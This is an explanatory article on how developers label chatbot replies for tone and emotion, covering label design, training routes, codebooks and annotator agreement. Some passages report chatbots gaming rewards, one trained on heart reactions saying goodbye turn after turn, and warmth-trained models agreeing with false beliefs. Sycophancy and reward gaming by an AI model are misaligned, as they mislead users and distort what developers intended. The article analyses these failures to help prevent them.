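# Labelling chatbot training data for tone and emotion, and what models learn from the labels

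## Labels for tone and feeling, and how they enter training

Chatbot developers want to control how a reply sounds as well as what it tells the user. They often collect example replies, tag each with a quality such as friendly, empathetic, playful or repetitive, and use the tags to train the language model behind the chatbot. Such a tag, or an equivalent score, is called an affective label. It describes the emotional or tonal quality of a reply as a reader perceives it. The annotator who assigns it may be a person or another language model. Developers ultimately want a certain emotional register, the overall tone of the chatbot's replies, which can range from cold and formal to warm and intimate.

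Suppose a user writes that every sourdough loaf they've baked for three weeks has come out flat. A chatbot might reply, "Three weeks of flat loaves would try anyone's patience. Your kitchen is probably too cold, so put the dough somewhere warmer and give it a few more hours." Or it might reply, "I'm sorry your bread isn't rising. It's frustrating when bread doesn't rise. Your kitchen is probably too cold, and a cold kitchen can be a problem. Put the dough somewhere warmer, and once it is somewhere warmer, give it a few more hours." Both replies give the same advice, but an annotator would probably label the shorter one friendly and the longer one repetitive.

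With a few thousand replies labelled like this, a developer could discard the repetitive ones and train the chatbot on the friendly ones. Or the developer could keep all the replies and put the label in front of each one during training, so that the word "friendly" in a later request makes the chatbot reply in that tone. The developer could also train a separate model to tell friendly replies from repetitive ones, and use its scores to train the chatbot to be more friendly and less repetitive.

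### How a chatbot is made

Each of those options acts at a particular point in a longer process, which starts with pretraining. A neural network processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

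Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on different text. Developers write or select conversations in which an assistant answers well, and train the model on these until it answers in the same manner by default. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through this stage and the later ones, completed Lambert's prompt with Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped generating text.

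Example replies show a model what to write but not what to avoid. Preference data also show what to avoid. A human or machine judge compares two replies to the same message, and the developer records which one the judge preferred.

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a single number for a reply. They usually fit it to the preference data with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B:

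$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The score only approximates what developers want, so enough optimisation against it produces replies that score well but read badly.

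### What a label can describe

Researchers who study emotion in chatbots use "label" for several different things, which are easy to confuse because they all use the same words (sad, happy, caring).

Some labels record the user's emotion. *EmplifAI* (2026), a Japanese dataset of medical conversations, starts from 28 such labels, including grief, gratitude and embarrassment. It contains ten situations for each label and 4,125 short dialogues between a patient and a supporter. The tag "grief" means that the patient is grieving, but it doesn't specify how the supporter should sound.

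Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) address that gap in *EmoStance*. They argue that two messages with the same emotion label may call for quite different replies, such as reassurance in one case and a careful question in the other. They had several language models vote on emoji for every utterance in a large collection of emotional conversations, and kept the spread of votes rather than just the winner. Votes on the user's turn represent the user's feeling, while votes on the next turn represent the tone of the reply, which the system learns to predict from the conversation so far. Only the labels for the tone of the reply are affective labels.

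A dataset can record the user's emotion and the tone of the reply separately. In *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026), which concerns spoken dialogue, each user query expresses one of seven emotion categories, and a language model writes three replies to it, one each with a positive, neutral and negative attitude. *Sympatheia* (2026), a voice assistant, separates the two further in one part of its training data. Its developers generated 500 emotionally neutral queries and gave each one 12 replies, one per target emotion. The user's words offer almost no clue to the right tone, so the model has to take it from the emotion setting that comes with the query. The rest of the dataset, roughly 12,000 examples, pairs emotional queries with fitting replies, so a model could infer the tone from the user's emotion and ignore the setting.

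Other labels record how the user reacted. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, labelling each message 1 if a user left a heart and 0 otherwise. They list other signals that could be used, including a thumbs up or down, whether the user continued the conversation, the sentiment of the user's next message, and whether the user came back the following day. No one judges the tone of the messages to produce these labels. When the researchers read the messages with hearts, they found encouraging ones, but also farewells and factual answers that users apparently took to be correct. The zeros are even harder to interpret, since only about 0.1% of messages get a heart and most of the others were presumably fine.

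Some tone labels describe a reply, and others record a fault. A "friendly" tone suits the baker but may not suit someone who wants the filing deadline for a tax appeal, so a developer needs to be able to turn it up and down. Hardly anyone wants a reply to be more "repetitive". The two kinds of label can apply to the same sentence, since an expression of sympathy that deserves the label "empathetic" once can deserve "repetitive" by its fifth appearance. An annotator who sees each reply alone will miss this. *ER-EDF* (2026), another project on spoken dialogue, generated replies that put emotional support in the foreground. Its developers worried that such replies would become formulaic, expressing empathy mechanically without following the conversation, so they generated a second set from the same inputs with a prompt that asked for a proportionate amount of empathy.

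### Three routes from label to behaviour

Conditioning means training with the label shown in the input, so that a user or developer can request the tone later. *HelpSteer* (2023) used a conditioning method called SteerLM. Its developers first trained a model to predict scores from 0 to 4 for nine attributes of a reply, including humour, creativity and toxicity. They then fine-tuned a language model to write replies with the attribute values given in its input. Whoever uses the model sets these values. In their tests, the developers set every attribute to 4 by default except creativity, humour and toxicity, which they set to 0. Bad examples can still be useful in this method, because a toxic reply labelled as toxic shows the model what a high toxicity score means, and so what to leave out when the score is 0.

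Developers can also use labels to choose which examples stay in the training set. The model is then trained on the remaining replies without their labels, so their tone becomes its default, with no label for adjusting it. This filtering can be automated. Lambert notes that reward models can filter data as well as guide reinforcement learning, and he describes rejection sampling, in which developers generate many replies, score them all and fine-tune on the best.

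The remaining route uses the label as a reward. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart reaction, then used that estimate as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. Instead of training a separate reward model, a developer can give a language model a rubric, a set of written criteria for scoring each reply. Training on a reward keeps generating new replies, so the chatbot can settle on a kind that was rare or absent in the labelled data, whereas filtering a fixed dataset can only favour replies already in it. In practice the two methods can overlap. Han and colleagues had the chatbot write four replies per prompt and updated it on the selected one, which is filtering, but they repeated this for some 10,000 steps, with new replies coming from the changing model.

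### When agreement is sycophancy

Friendly and supportive replies often agree with the user, so anyone who labels for those qualities needs to know when agreement is a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing what users claim, want or believe about themselves when the reply ought to correct them, add a caveat or push back. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses arithmetic as an example. A chatbot's agreement is genuine if the user believes that 18 − 12 = 6, but sycophantic if the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. The reply could be "Yes, that's right" in both cases, so an annotator has to see the user's claim and know the correct answer to label it.

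Most conversations are less clear-cut than a subtraction problem. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' worked examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months, the user's daughter has fallen ill, and the user plans to open multiple accounts to wreck the landlord's ratings. Sympathy for the user's anger is appropriate, and both sample replies offer it equally. The reply classified as sycophantic also treats the fake accounts as a way of sharing what happened. The good reply tells the user to post one honest, documented review instead.

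*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It counts a reply as sycophantic when agreement displaces the model's independent judgement, not merely because the reply is polite, warm or appropriately empathetic. A reply can be sycophantic without stating anything false, for instance by proceeding as though a doubtful premise were true. The term is still unsettled, however. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that two researchers replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two versions of one paper. Inappropriate agreement is the more useful definition for labelling because it requires the annotator to assess the user's claim before the reply. This definition has a drawback, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, because their scoring depends on reference answers, and questions of taste, values or personal advice often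 have none.

### What else a label teaches

Of the two replies about bread, the friendly one is also shorter, contains no apology, and picks up a detail from the user's message. If those properties occur together across the whole dataset, the model has no way to learn from the training which one the annotator meant. It learns whatever distinguishes the labelled examples, which may include much more than friendliness. A confound is a property that tends to occur together with a label and that a model may learn in its place.

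Even carefully written pairs of replies can differ in more than tone. To illustrate style, Lambert gives a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply recommends practising the slides a few times, while the warm one recommends a single run-through and picking one or two points for the audience to remember. A model trained on many such pairs would learn the difference in advice along with the difference in tone.

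Han and colleagues optimised chatbots in a real product to draw heart emoji from users. In their training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a conversation. The chatbot optimised hardest for hearts became more cheerful and drew 28% more of them. It also used "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in some conversations said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. The researchers had watched for a well-known confound, reply length, but it barely changed, so this check did not catch the increase in farewells.

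A stray "bye" is easy to notice, and so were the goblins discussed in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, which describes a reward signal that favoured them. Agreement is harder to spot. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that models they had trained to sound warm agreed with false beliefs more often.

Sometimes a label's definition itself rewards more than the intended quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write a rubric for supportiveness, in a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The researchers had deliberately searched for values that would go wrong in this way, so the example is weak evidence of how often it happens. A developer can find and remove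 such wording before anyone labels a reply. No definition could have kept "bye" out of Meta's data, though, because users left hearts for their own reasons.

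## Choosing the labels and defining them

A developer labelling replies has to decide which qualities to record, what scale to use, and how much of the conversation to show annotators. These choices varied widely across earlier projects, largely because the labels had different uses.

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had annotators label 58,000 Reddit comments to train classifiers that recognise emotion in text. The annotators read each comment without its thread and ticked the emotions the writer seemed to express. For *Image-Chat*, Shuster, Humeau and colleagues (2018) assigned the labels before the text was written. They gave each of two speakers a style, such as "sweet" or "skeptical", and asked the pair to chat about a photo in those styles. An assigned style is an instruction to a writer, so it becomes an affective label only once a reader confirms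 that the text fits it. Separate annotators checked part of the data and judged that 83.1% of utterances clearly fit the assigned style.

For *LaMDA*, a report on a Google chatbot, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. They then used the answers to train the model to pick the best of several candidate replies. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write and rate conversations that anyone could use to train an assistant.

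Language models now do much of this work. *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from conversations that were missing one side or the emotion labels. A language model filled in the missing parts, and a speech synthesiser voiced the result to make training data for a spoken chatbot.

| Project | Labels | Unit labelled | Scale | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
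| Shuster and colleagues, 2018 | 215 styles | One speaker in a short dialogue | One style per speaker, assigned in advance | Training chatbots to talk engagingly in a given style |
| Demszky and colleagues, 2020 | 27 emotions, plus neutral | One comment, without context | Present or absent, several allowed | Training emotion classifiers |
| Thoppilan and colleagues, 2022 | Sensible, specific, interesting | One reply, in context | Yes, no or maybe | Picking the best candidate reply |
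| Kilcher and colleagues, 2023 | Quality, creativity, humour, helpfulness, violence, rudeness, plus five content flags | One message, with the thread before it | Five points for the six qualities, yes or no for the flags | Open training data for assistants |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 20 emotions | The user's line and the reply, separately | One emotion each; normal or high intensity for the voice | Making emotional speech for training |

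### How many labels, and who chooses the words

A long list of labels preserves distinctions but is harder for annotators and models to apply. Demszky and colleagues trained a classifier on their data. Its average F1 score, which would be 1 if there were no missed labels or false alarms, was 0.46 on the full list, 0.64 when they merged the emotions into six broad groups, and 0.69 when they grouped them only by sentiment.

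Some styles in the Image-Chat list overlap. The list, reproduced in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020), has "warm", "sweet" and "sympathetic" as three separate positive styles, while "mellow", defined as "soothing, sweet", is neutral. The overlap does little harm when a writer receives one style and tries to sound like it, but an annotator who had to choose among all 215 styles for a finished reply would often be guessing.

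A good way to decide whether to split a label is to ask whether the developer would use the two halves differently. A developer who would train on "warm" and "sympathetic" replies in the same way needs only one of those labels. Feng, Lubis and colleagues (2021), in *EmoWOZ*, used a similar test for the emotions of people using a booking and information service. They asked what had caused the emotion, whether it was positive or negative, and whether the user was polite. Combining the answers gave too many categories, so they kept those that occurred in the data and affected how the system should act. For instance, they separated "dissatisfied" from "abusive" because the two call for very different responses. They also ran trials to see which categories they could easily explain to annotators.

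Annotators who write their own labels will notice qualities that the designer forgot, but they will also write "kind", "caring" and "sweet" for the same reply, and someone has to merge them afterwards. Demszky and colleagues used free text only while they were building their list of emotions. They ran pilots on 3,000 and then 2,000 comments, with a box where annotators could suggest missing emotions. They added six, including relief and remorse, and dropped five that annotators had rarely chosen or had disagreed about, including boredom and calmness. They then kept the list unchanged for the main round. Starting with free text and then moving to a fixed list seems right for tone labels too.

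A fixed list needs stricter enforcement when the annotator is a language model. Wang and colleagues required the model to copy a single word exactly from their list of 20, which includes "gentle" and "playful". They banned compound labels and qualifiers such as "very" or "slightly", and threw away any output in the wrong format. These rules keep the labels usable by a speech synthesiser, but the model can't label a reply as both amused and sympathetic. The researchers also think that emotion labels don't track a tone that shifts during a conversation well. They use such labels only to prepare the chatbot's training data, and the finished chatbot doesn't take them as input.

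### Scales and comparisons

A yes/no label is quick to assign, and its definition needs only one cutoff. But it gives a mildly friendly reply the same label as a gushing one. A developer who wants to turn friendliness up and down later needs a graded scale, like the 0-to-4 scale in HelpSteer.

A rating scale helps only if annotators mean the same thing by each score. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) used sliders that ran from "performed very poorly" to "performed very well" and recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. That captures small differences in one person's opinion, but one participant's 70 may be another's 85. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) instead has a language model score humour from 0 to 10, using a description of each band of scores. For example, replies that score 6–8 are pleasant and raise a smile, while those that score 9 or 10 are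 hilarious.

This humour scale has a different problem because it mixes how funny a reply is with whether it should be funny. Under its instructions, a funeral eulogy should be serious, and lack of humour should count against a reply only where the user or the context invites humour. Yet no band describes a good eulogy without jokes. The lowest band covers both jokes that ruin the mood and replies that sound mechanical, so a score of 1 could mean too much humour or too little.

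*LikeBench* (2025) scores only fit. Its humour score depends on whether the assistant joked at appropriate moments and in the user's preferred style, which may be no jokes at all, so a completely serious reply can earn full marks. A developer needs to know the fit when choosing which replies to keep, but needs to know the amount when conditioning a model, because the label has to show how much humour each example contains. A developer who plans to do both should collect both labels.

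The codebook should also state which end of each scale is good. Kilcher and colleagues mention politeness and harmlessness when they describe how volunteers rated messages, but the labels they list for the published data are rudeness and violence. Anyone who kept the messages with high scores on every scale would select rude ones.

Labels can also depend on one another. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that a chatbot can score well on sensibleness by giving safe, generic replies. A trivial program that replied "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to everything else reached 70%. The specificity label, which they took from earlier work on a chatbot called Meena, distinguishes generic replies from specific ones. "Me too" is a sensible response to someone who loves Eurovision, but it would suit many other messages. If a crowdworker didn't mark a reply as sensible, the researchers skipped the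 questions about specificity and interestingness and recorded "no" for both. This saves work and stops a chatbot from getting credit for replies that are specific but make no sense. But some replies are then labelled "not interesting" when nobody has considered whether they were, so leaving the label blank would be safer for training data.

Developers can avoid having to define what a 3 means on a rating scale by showing annotators two replies and asking which is friendlier. Comparisons are also the natural input for a reward model. But a comparison records only which reply was friendlier, so it doesn't show when both were cold. Kilcher and colleagues had volunteers rate individual messages and also rank alternative replies to the same message. Questions about tone should name the quality, such as friendliness, because annotators who are asked only which reply is better may choose one for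 its accuracy or length.

### Why repetition needs the conversation

Context affects most labels to some degree. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis of GoEmotions comments which found that more emotion labels fit a comment when the reader lacks its context. *Context Does Matter* (2024) found that crowdworkers judged chatbot replies more consistently when they saw more of the dialogue or an automatically generated substitute for it.

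Whether a reply is "repetitive" can depend entirely on the context. Suppose a chatbot tells the baker with the flat loaves, "That sounds frustrating. Try putting the dough somewhere warmer." This is fine as a first reply, but it is repetitive if the baker has just explained that a warmer spot made no difference. A labeller can sometimes tell that a reply is repetitive from the reply alone, for example when it makes the same point three times, but needs to see the earlier conversation to rule repetition out.

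Annotators should therefore see everything up to the reply, as Feng and colleagues arranged for their emotion labels, and they should see the original wording. A summary may be enough to judge whether a reply is relevant, but *Context Does Matter* reports that language models sometimes got the order of the dialogue wrong, or lost the user's way of speaking, when they generated the missing context. Annotators need those details to check for repetition. Each reply should still have its own label, because a single score for the whole conversation wouldn't show which reply to remove.

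Even with a full transcript, a labeller can't tell which phrases a chatbot uses on everyone. If it opens every conversation with "What a great question!", each transcript contains the phrase only once. The direct check is to compare replies to many different users. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) used a method that takes less work, asking people to mark any reply in their own conversation that could have been used in many different situations. This will catch a good deal of stock phrasing, but also bland replies that the chatbot has used only once.

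### What counts as warmth

Labels such as "friendly" and "empathetic" are often defined loosely because their meanings seem obvious. *WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a test for spoken chatbots, assesses "spoken friendliness" by everyday vocabulary, natural phrasing and rapport, which can be built through confirmations, among other ways. In one of its examples, "You got it! The calculation is spot on" is better than a stiff statement that the answer is correct. That's reasonable when the calculation is right, and the researchers treat factual correctness as the foundation. But an annotator who has learned from such examples that "You got it!" is friendly may still label it friendly when it follows a wrong calculation.

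"Validation" is similarly ambiguous. The instructions for generating *Sympatheia*'s training data call for "grounded validation" when the user is angry, which could mean acknowledging the anger or agreeing, for example, that a landlord deserves fake reviews. The supportiveness rubric that Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtained from a language model explicitly rewarded validating the user's views.

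Social psychology offers a tighter definition of warmth. In the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu published in 2002, people judge others on warmth and competence. Warmth is whether someone seems to mean well, and includes friendliness and sincerity. Competence is whether they seem able to carry out their intentions. The psychologists developed the model to explain stereotypes of social groups. For instance, their American respondents tended to see elderly people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but cold. A chatbot's reply is warm to the degree that it leads the reader to infer good intentions and friendliness.

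This definition of warmth doesn't require agreement. A friend who points out a mistake in your tax return before you send it is being warm. But the definition alone won't separate warmth from agreement, because it depends on what readers infer, and some readers will take agreement as a sign of goodwill. Demszky and colleagues defined "caring" as showing kindness and concern, and "approval" as having or expressing a favourable opinion. A codebook for chatbot replies also needs a separate label for agreement.

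### A worked codebook

Suppose the baker now writes that the loaves are flat because they contain no sugar, and that yeast can't work without it. This is false, because the yeast in sourdough feeds on sugars from the flour. The entries below use yes/no labels and invented replies.

| | Friendly | Repetitive | Agrees with the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The wording suggests that the writer means well by this user. Ignore whether the reply agrees with the user. | The reply restates something already in the reply or the conversation, and the restatement adds nothing. | The reply states that the user's claim is true, or gives advice that assumes it. Sympathy with a feeling doesn't count. |
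| Yes | "Three weeks of flat loaves would try anyone's patience. I'd check how cold your kitchen is." | The baker has said that a warmer spot didn't help, and the reply suggests a warmer spot. | "Yes, yeast needs sugar. Add a spoonful next time." |
| No | "Low temperatures slow fermentation. Relocate the dough." | The baker asks to see the steps again, and the reply lists them again. | "Sourdough doesn't need added sugar. Check the temperature." |
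| Borderline | "Great question! Low temperatures slow fermentation. Relocate the dough." Ruling: no. The opening would fit any message. | A recipe gives the oven temperature at the top and again at the baking step. Ruling: no. The baker needs it there. | "I can see why you'd suspect the sugar. How much will you add next time?" Ruling: yes. The question assumes the claim. |

The rulings on borderline cases probably help annotators most, because annotators can usually sort the clear cases on their own. The ruling on "Great question!" also guards against a confound, since annotators might otherwise label anything with a cheerful opening as friendly.

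The codebook should also include a reply that is warm and corrects the user: "Plenty of people are told that, so no wonder you've been worrying about the sugar. Sourdough rises without any, though, because the yeast feeds on the flour. I'd look at your cold kitchen first, and I hope the next loaf makes up for the last three weeks." The correct labels are yes for friendly and no for agreement. The label for repetitive is also no if the cold kitchen hasn't come up before. The curt reply "Yes, yeast needs sugar" is a no for friendly and a yes for agreement. Annotators who see both examples during training have less reason to treat friendliness and agreement as the same quality.

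Because agreement isn't always sycophantic, the codebook also needs a column for whether the user's claim is true, false or open to dispute. Annotators should leave the agreement label blank when the user has made no claim. *HelpSteer2* (2024) includes a partial precedent under correctness, a checkbox for replies that fail to address a false premise or mistake in the prompt. With tone, agreement and truth in separate columns, a developer can find every friendly reply that endorses a false claim and decide what to do with it before training.

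## Collecting the labels and measuring agreement

A codebook that seems clear to its author may still confuse the people who apply it. To check, a developer needs at least two annotators to label the same replies without seeing each other's answers.

### Training and pilots

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) developed 16 yes/no labels for chatbot replies, including "empathetic" and "redundant", and revised the definitions through a series of pilots. Annotators then practised on three conversations that the researchers had written and labelled in advance. After each one, they saw where their labels differed from the researchers' and read an explanation. The third conversation was also a test, and for most labels, annotators could start the real task only if they made mistakes on at most two of the chatbot's turns. The main round covered 400 conversations, and a second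 annotator labelled a random 100 of them to measure agreement. Annotators agreed more on most of these labels than on ratings from 1 to 5 or comparisons of whole conversations.

This kind of test works well for repetition, because the researchers can usually show why an answer is wrong. For friendliness, it may exclude people who read tone differently from the researchers. The remaining annotators will agree more, partly because the test selected people who read tone as the researchers do.

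*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) describes training annotators through discussion. Two annotators in Pakistan labelled 50 health queries, then another 50, then 100, and met after each round to clear up misunderstandings. They then labelled 1,296 more queries independently. The researchers left the queries used to train the annotators out of their later experiments, which was sensible because annotators who have discussed a query can't label it independently.

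In a pilot, the disagreements are more useful than the overall agreement score. An annotator who labelled "Great question!" friendly because she had forgotten the codebook's ruling on it needs more training, but if no ruling covers the reply, the developer should add one. The developer should then test the revised codebook on new replies, since annotators will remember the ones they argued about.

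A pilot can also reveal labels that duplicate each other. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts answered nine questions about supportive messages, including whether the reader would feel understood, validated or accepted. Their answers to eight of the nine could be predicted almost completely from their answers to the other questions. A developer who saw this in a pilot could drop several questions and spend the money on more annotators.

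### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators have labelled the same 200 replies.

| | Friendly | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 4 |
| Both say no | 60 | 180 |
| Only the first says yes | 30 | 8 |
| Only the second says yes | 20 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 75% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 51% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Raw agreement is higher for "repetitive" than for the other label, but that doesn't show it is more reliable. Each annotator used it for only 12 replies, so they were bound to agree on most of the others. Someone who answered "no" to every reply without reading it would agree with either annotator 94% of the time, which is more often than the annotators agree with each other.

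Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

For "friendly", the first annotator said yes to 120 replies (60%) and the second to 110 (55%). If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said yes to 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of the replies and no to 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Chance agreement is therefore 51%, and

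$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49$$

For "repetitive", each annotator said yes to 6% of the replies and no to 94%. Chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or about 88.7%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29$$

Kappa can also be misleading when one label is rare. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give the example of two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the dogs passed, with the vets still agreeing on 53, kappa rose to 0.77. They warn against comparing kappas across datasets with different proportions of yes and no answers, and consider the usual cutoffs for "good" or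 "fair" agreement somewhat arbitrary.

Critics also object to how kappa estimates chance agreement. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains, the formula treats annotators as if they were always guessing. When two careful readers correctly agree that most replies aren't repetitive, that agreement adds little to their score. The 0.29 may therefore understate how well the annotators agreed.

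Positive agreement avoids this dispute because it leaves out the replies that neither annotator gave the label. It is twice the number of shared yeses, divided by the total number of yeses from both annotators. That gives 78% for "friendly" and 33% for "repetitive". The annotators agreed on only four of the 20 replies that at least one of them found repetitive, so the label isn't ready for use, however one calculates chance agreement.

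Real annotators show a milder version of this pattern. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, analysed 1,634 chatbot replies that two people had labelled. The annotators agreed on 93.5% of replies for "redundant" and 77.1% for "empathetic", but positive agreement was 59% for "redundant" and 70% for "empathetic". Kappa, calculated from these figures, is slightly above 0.5 for both labels.

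Rare labels also need larger samples. If each annotator in the worked example had said yes to one more of the replies that only the other had labelled "repetitive", kappa for that label would have been 0.42 instead of 0.29. To find more repetitive replies, a developer can add ones that a text search flags as reusing earlier wording. Kappa will probably rise on that sample, as it did for the dogs, so it won't measure agreement on ordinary replies.

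### Who labels, and what they see

Experts often agree with one another more than other people do. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had several groups rate the same conversations on how well the chatbot understood the user's emotions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle graded scales and more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.59 among chatbot developers, 0.26 among crowdworkers and 0.17 among students who hadn't taken part in the conversations. There were only three developers, all from the same university project, so they may have learned to judge chatbots in the same way. The developers also tended to see larger differences between chatbots than the other groups did. The researchers advise against using developers to find out what laypeople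 would think.

In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) found that crowdworkers who had evaluated chatbots before agreed less with one another about readability and coherence than newcomers did. The two groups differed in size, which may explain part of the gap.

Kumar and colleagues compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 conversations in which one person supports another. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences on a rating scale more than small ones. The table shows some of their 21 questions. The first column of figures gives the median kappa between pairs of experts. The other columns compare ratings by crowdworkers or Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, with the experts' median rating.

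| Question about the supportive reply | Experts with each other | Crowdworkers with experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it express warmth, compassion or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Does it offer practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Would it make the person feel validated? | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
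| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Crowdworkers did well on the question closest to warmth, for which they had received an hour of training. They did badly at spotting dismissive replies. The experts considered "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third that it showed understanding, and a fourth that it encouraged the person to say more. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

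The experts may still have been wrong about how the replies felt. For nine of the questions, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of these, their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support seekers and crowdworkers were both just being generous. That is possible, but an affective label is supposed to record what a reader perceives. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* deliberately used lay annotators because patients are the ones who perceive a clinician's empathy.

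The best annotators for the label "friendly" are people like the chatbot's eventual users, even if they agree with each other less than experts would. Hearts and other reactions come from actual users, but may reflect things other than tone. Experts are better suited to labels with a technical definition, such as a particular counselling technique. For "agrees with the user's claim", annotators mostly need to read carefully, although someone with subject knowledge has to decide whether the claim is true.

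Annotators' answers also depend on how much of the conversation they see. In *Context Does Matter*, crowdworkers judged replies from 40 conversations about films. Their agreement (kappa) on whether a recommendation was relevant was 0.53 when they saw no earlier messages, 0.61 when they saw some and 0.70 when they saw them all. Agreement on whether the reply was useful rose from 0.64 to 0.68, then fell to 0.56. Annotators judging usefulness also saw the user's next message, which the researchers think is why they agreed fairly well even without the earlier ones. The researchers attribute the fall to ambiguity introduced by the full conversation.

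Crowdworkers who saw no earlier messages also gave more favourable ratings, apparently because they had no evidence against the reply. Two people checking for repetition without the earlier messages could agree perfectly that a repetitive reply is fine, so a high kappa doesn't show that they saw enough of the conversation to judge the reply.

### Whether disagreement is error

Annotators may disagree because they hold different views of the right label, or because they apply their own views inconsistently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats these as separate sources of variation. A developer can check for inconsistency by having annotators relabel some of the replies a few weeks later. If one annotator calls "Relocate the dough" unfriendly both times and another calls it friendly both times, they disagree because they have different standards, not because either is careless.

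Carelessness probably causes a minority of disagreements between annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, two collections of human judgements on chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error. Those datasets aren't specifically about tone, but real differences of opinion are probably at least as common there.

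Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined how annotators disagree. Two annotators who labelled most of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* gave the same first emotion to 42% of the passages but had at least one emotion in common for 62%, so much of their apparent disagreement came from choosing different emotions first. The researchers also reanalysed GoEmotions and found that some of its 82 annotators ticked more emotions than others for the same comments. Some also tended to combine particular pairs of labels, such as sadness and grief, while others tended to keep them apart.

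Missing answers can also look like disagreement. A third annotator of the Hemingway text labelled only 184 of its 1,677 passages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, this annotator's agreement with the first was 0.08 for the whole book and 0.39 for those 184 passages. Even the higher figure is hard to interpret, because those passages may have been easier; the other two annotators also agreed more on them. The labelling form should therefore have separate answers for "no" and "can't tell", and a blank shouldn't count as either.

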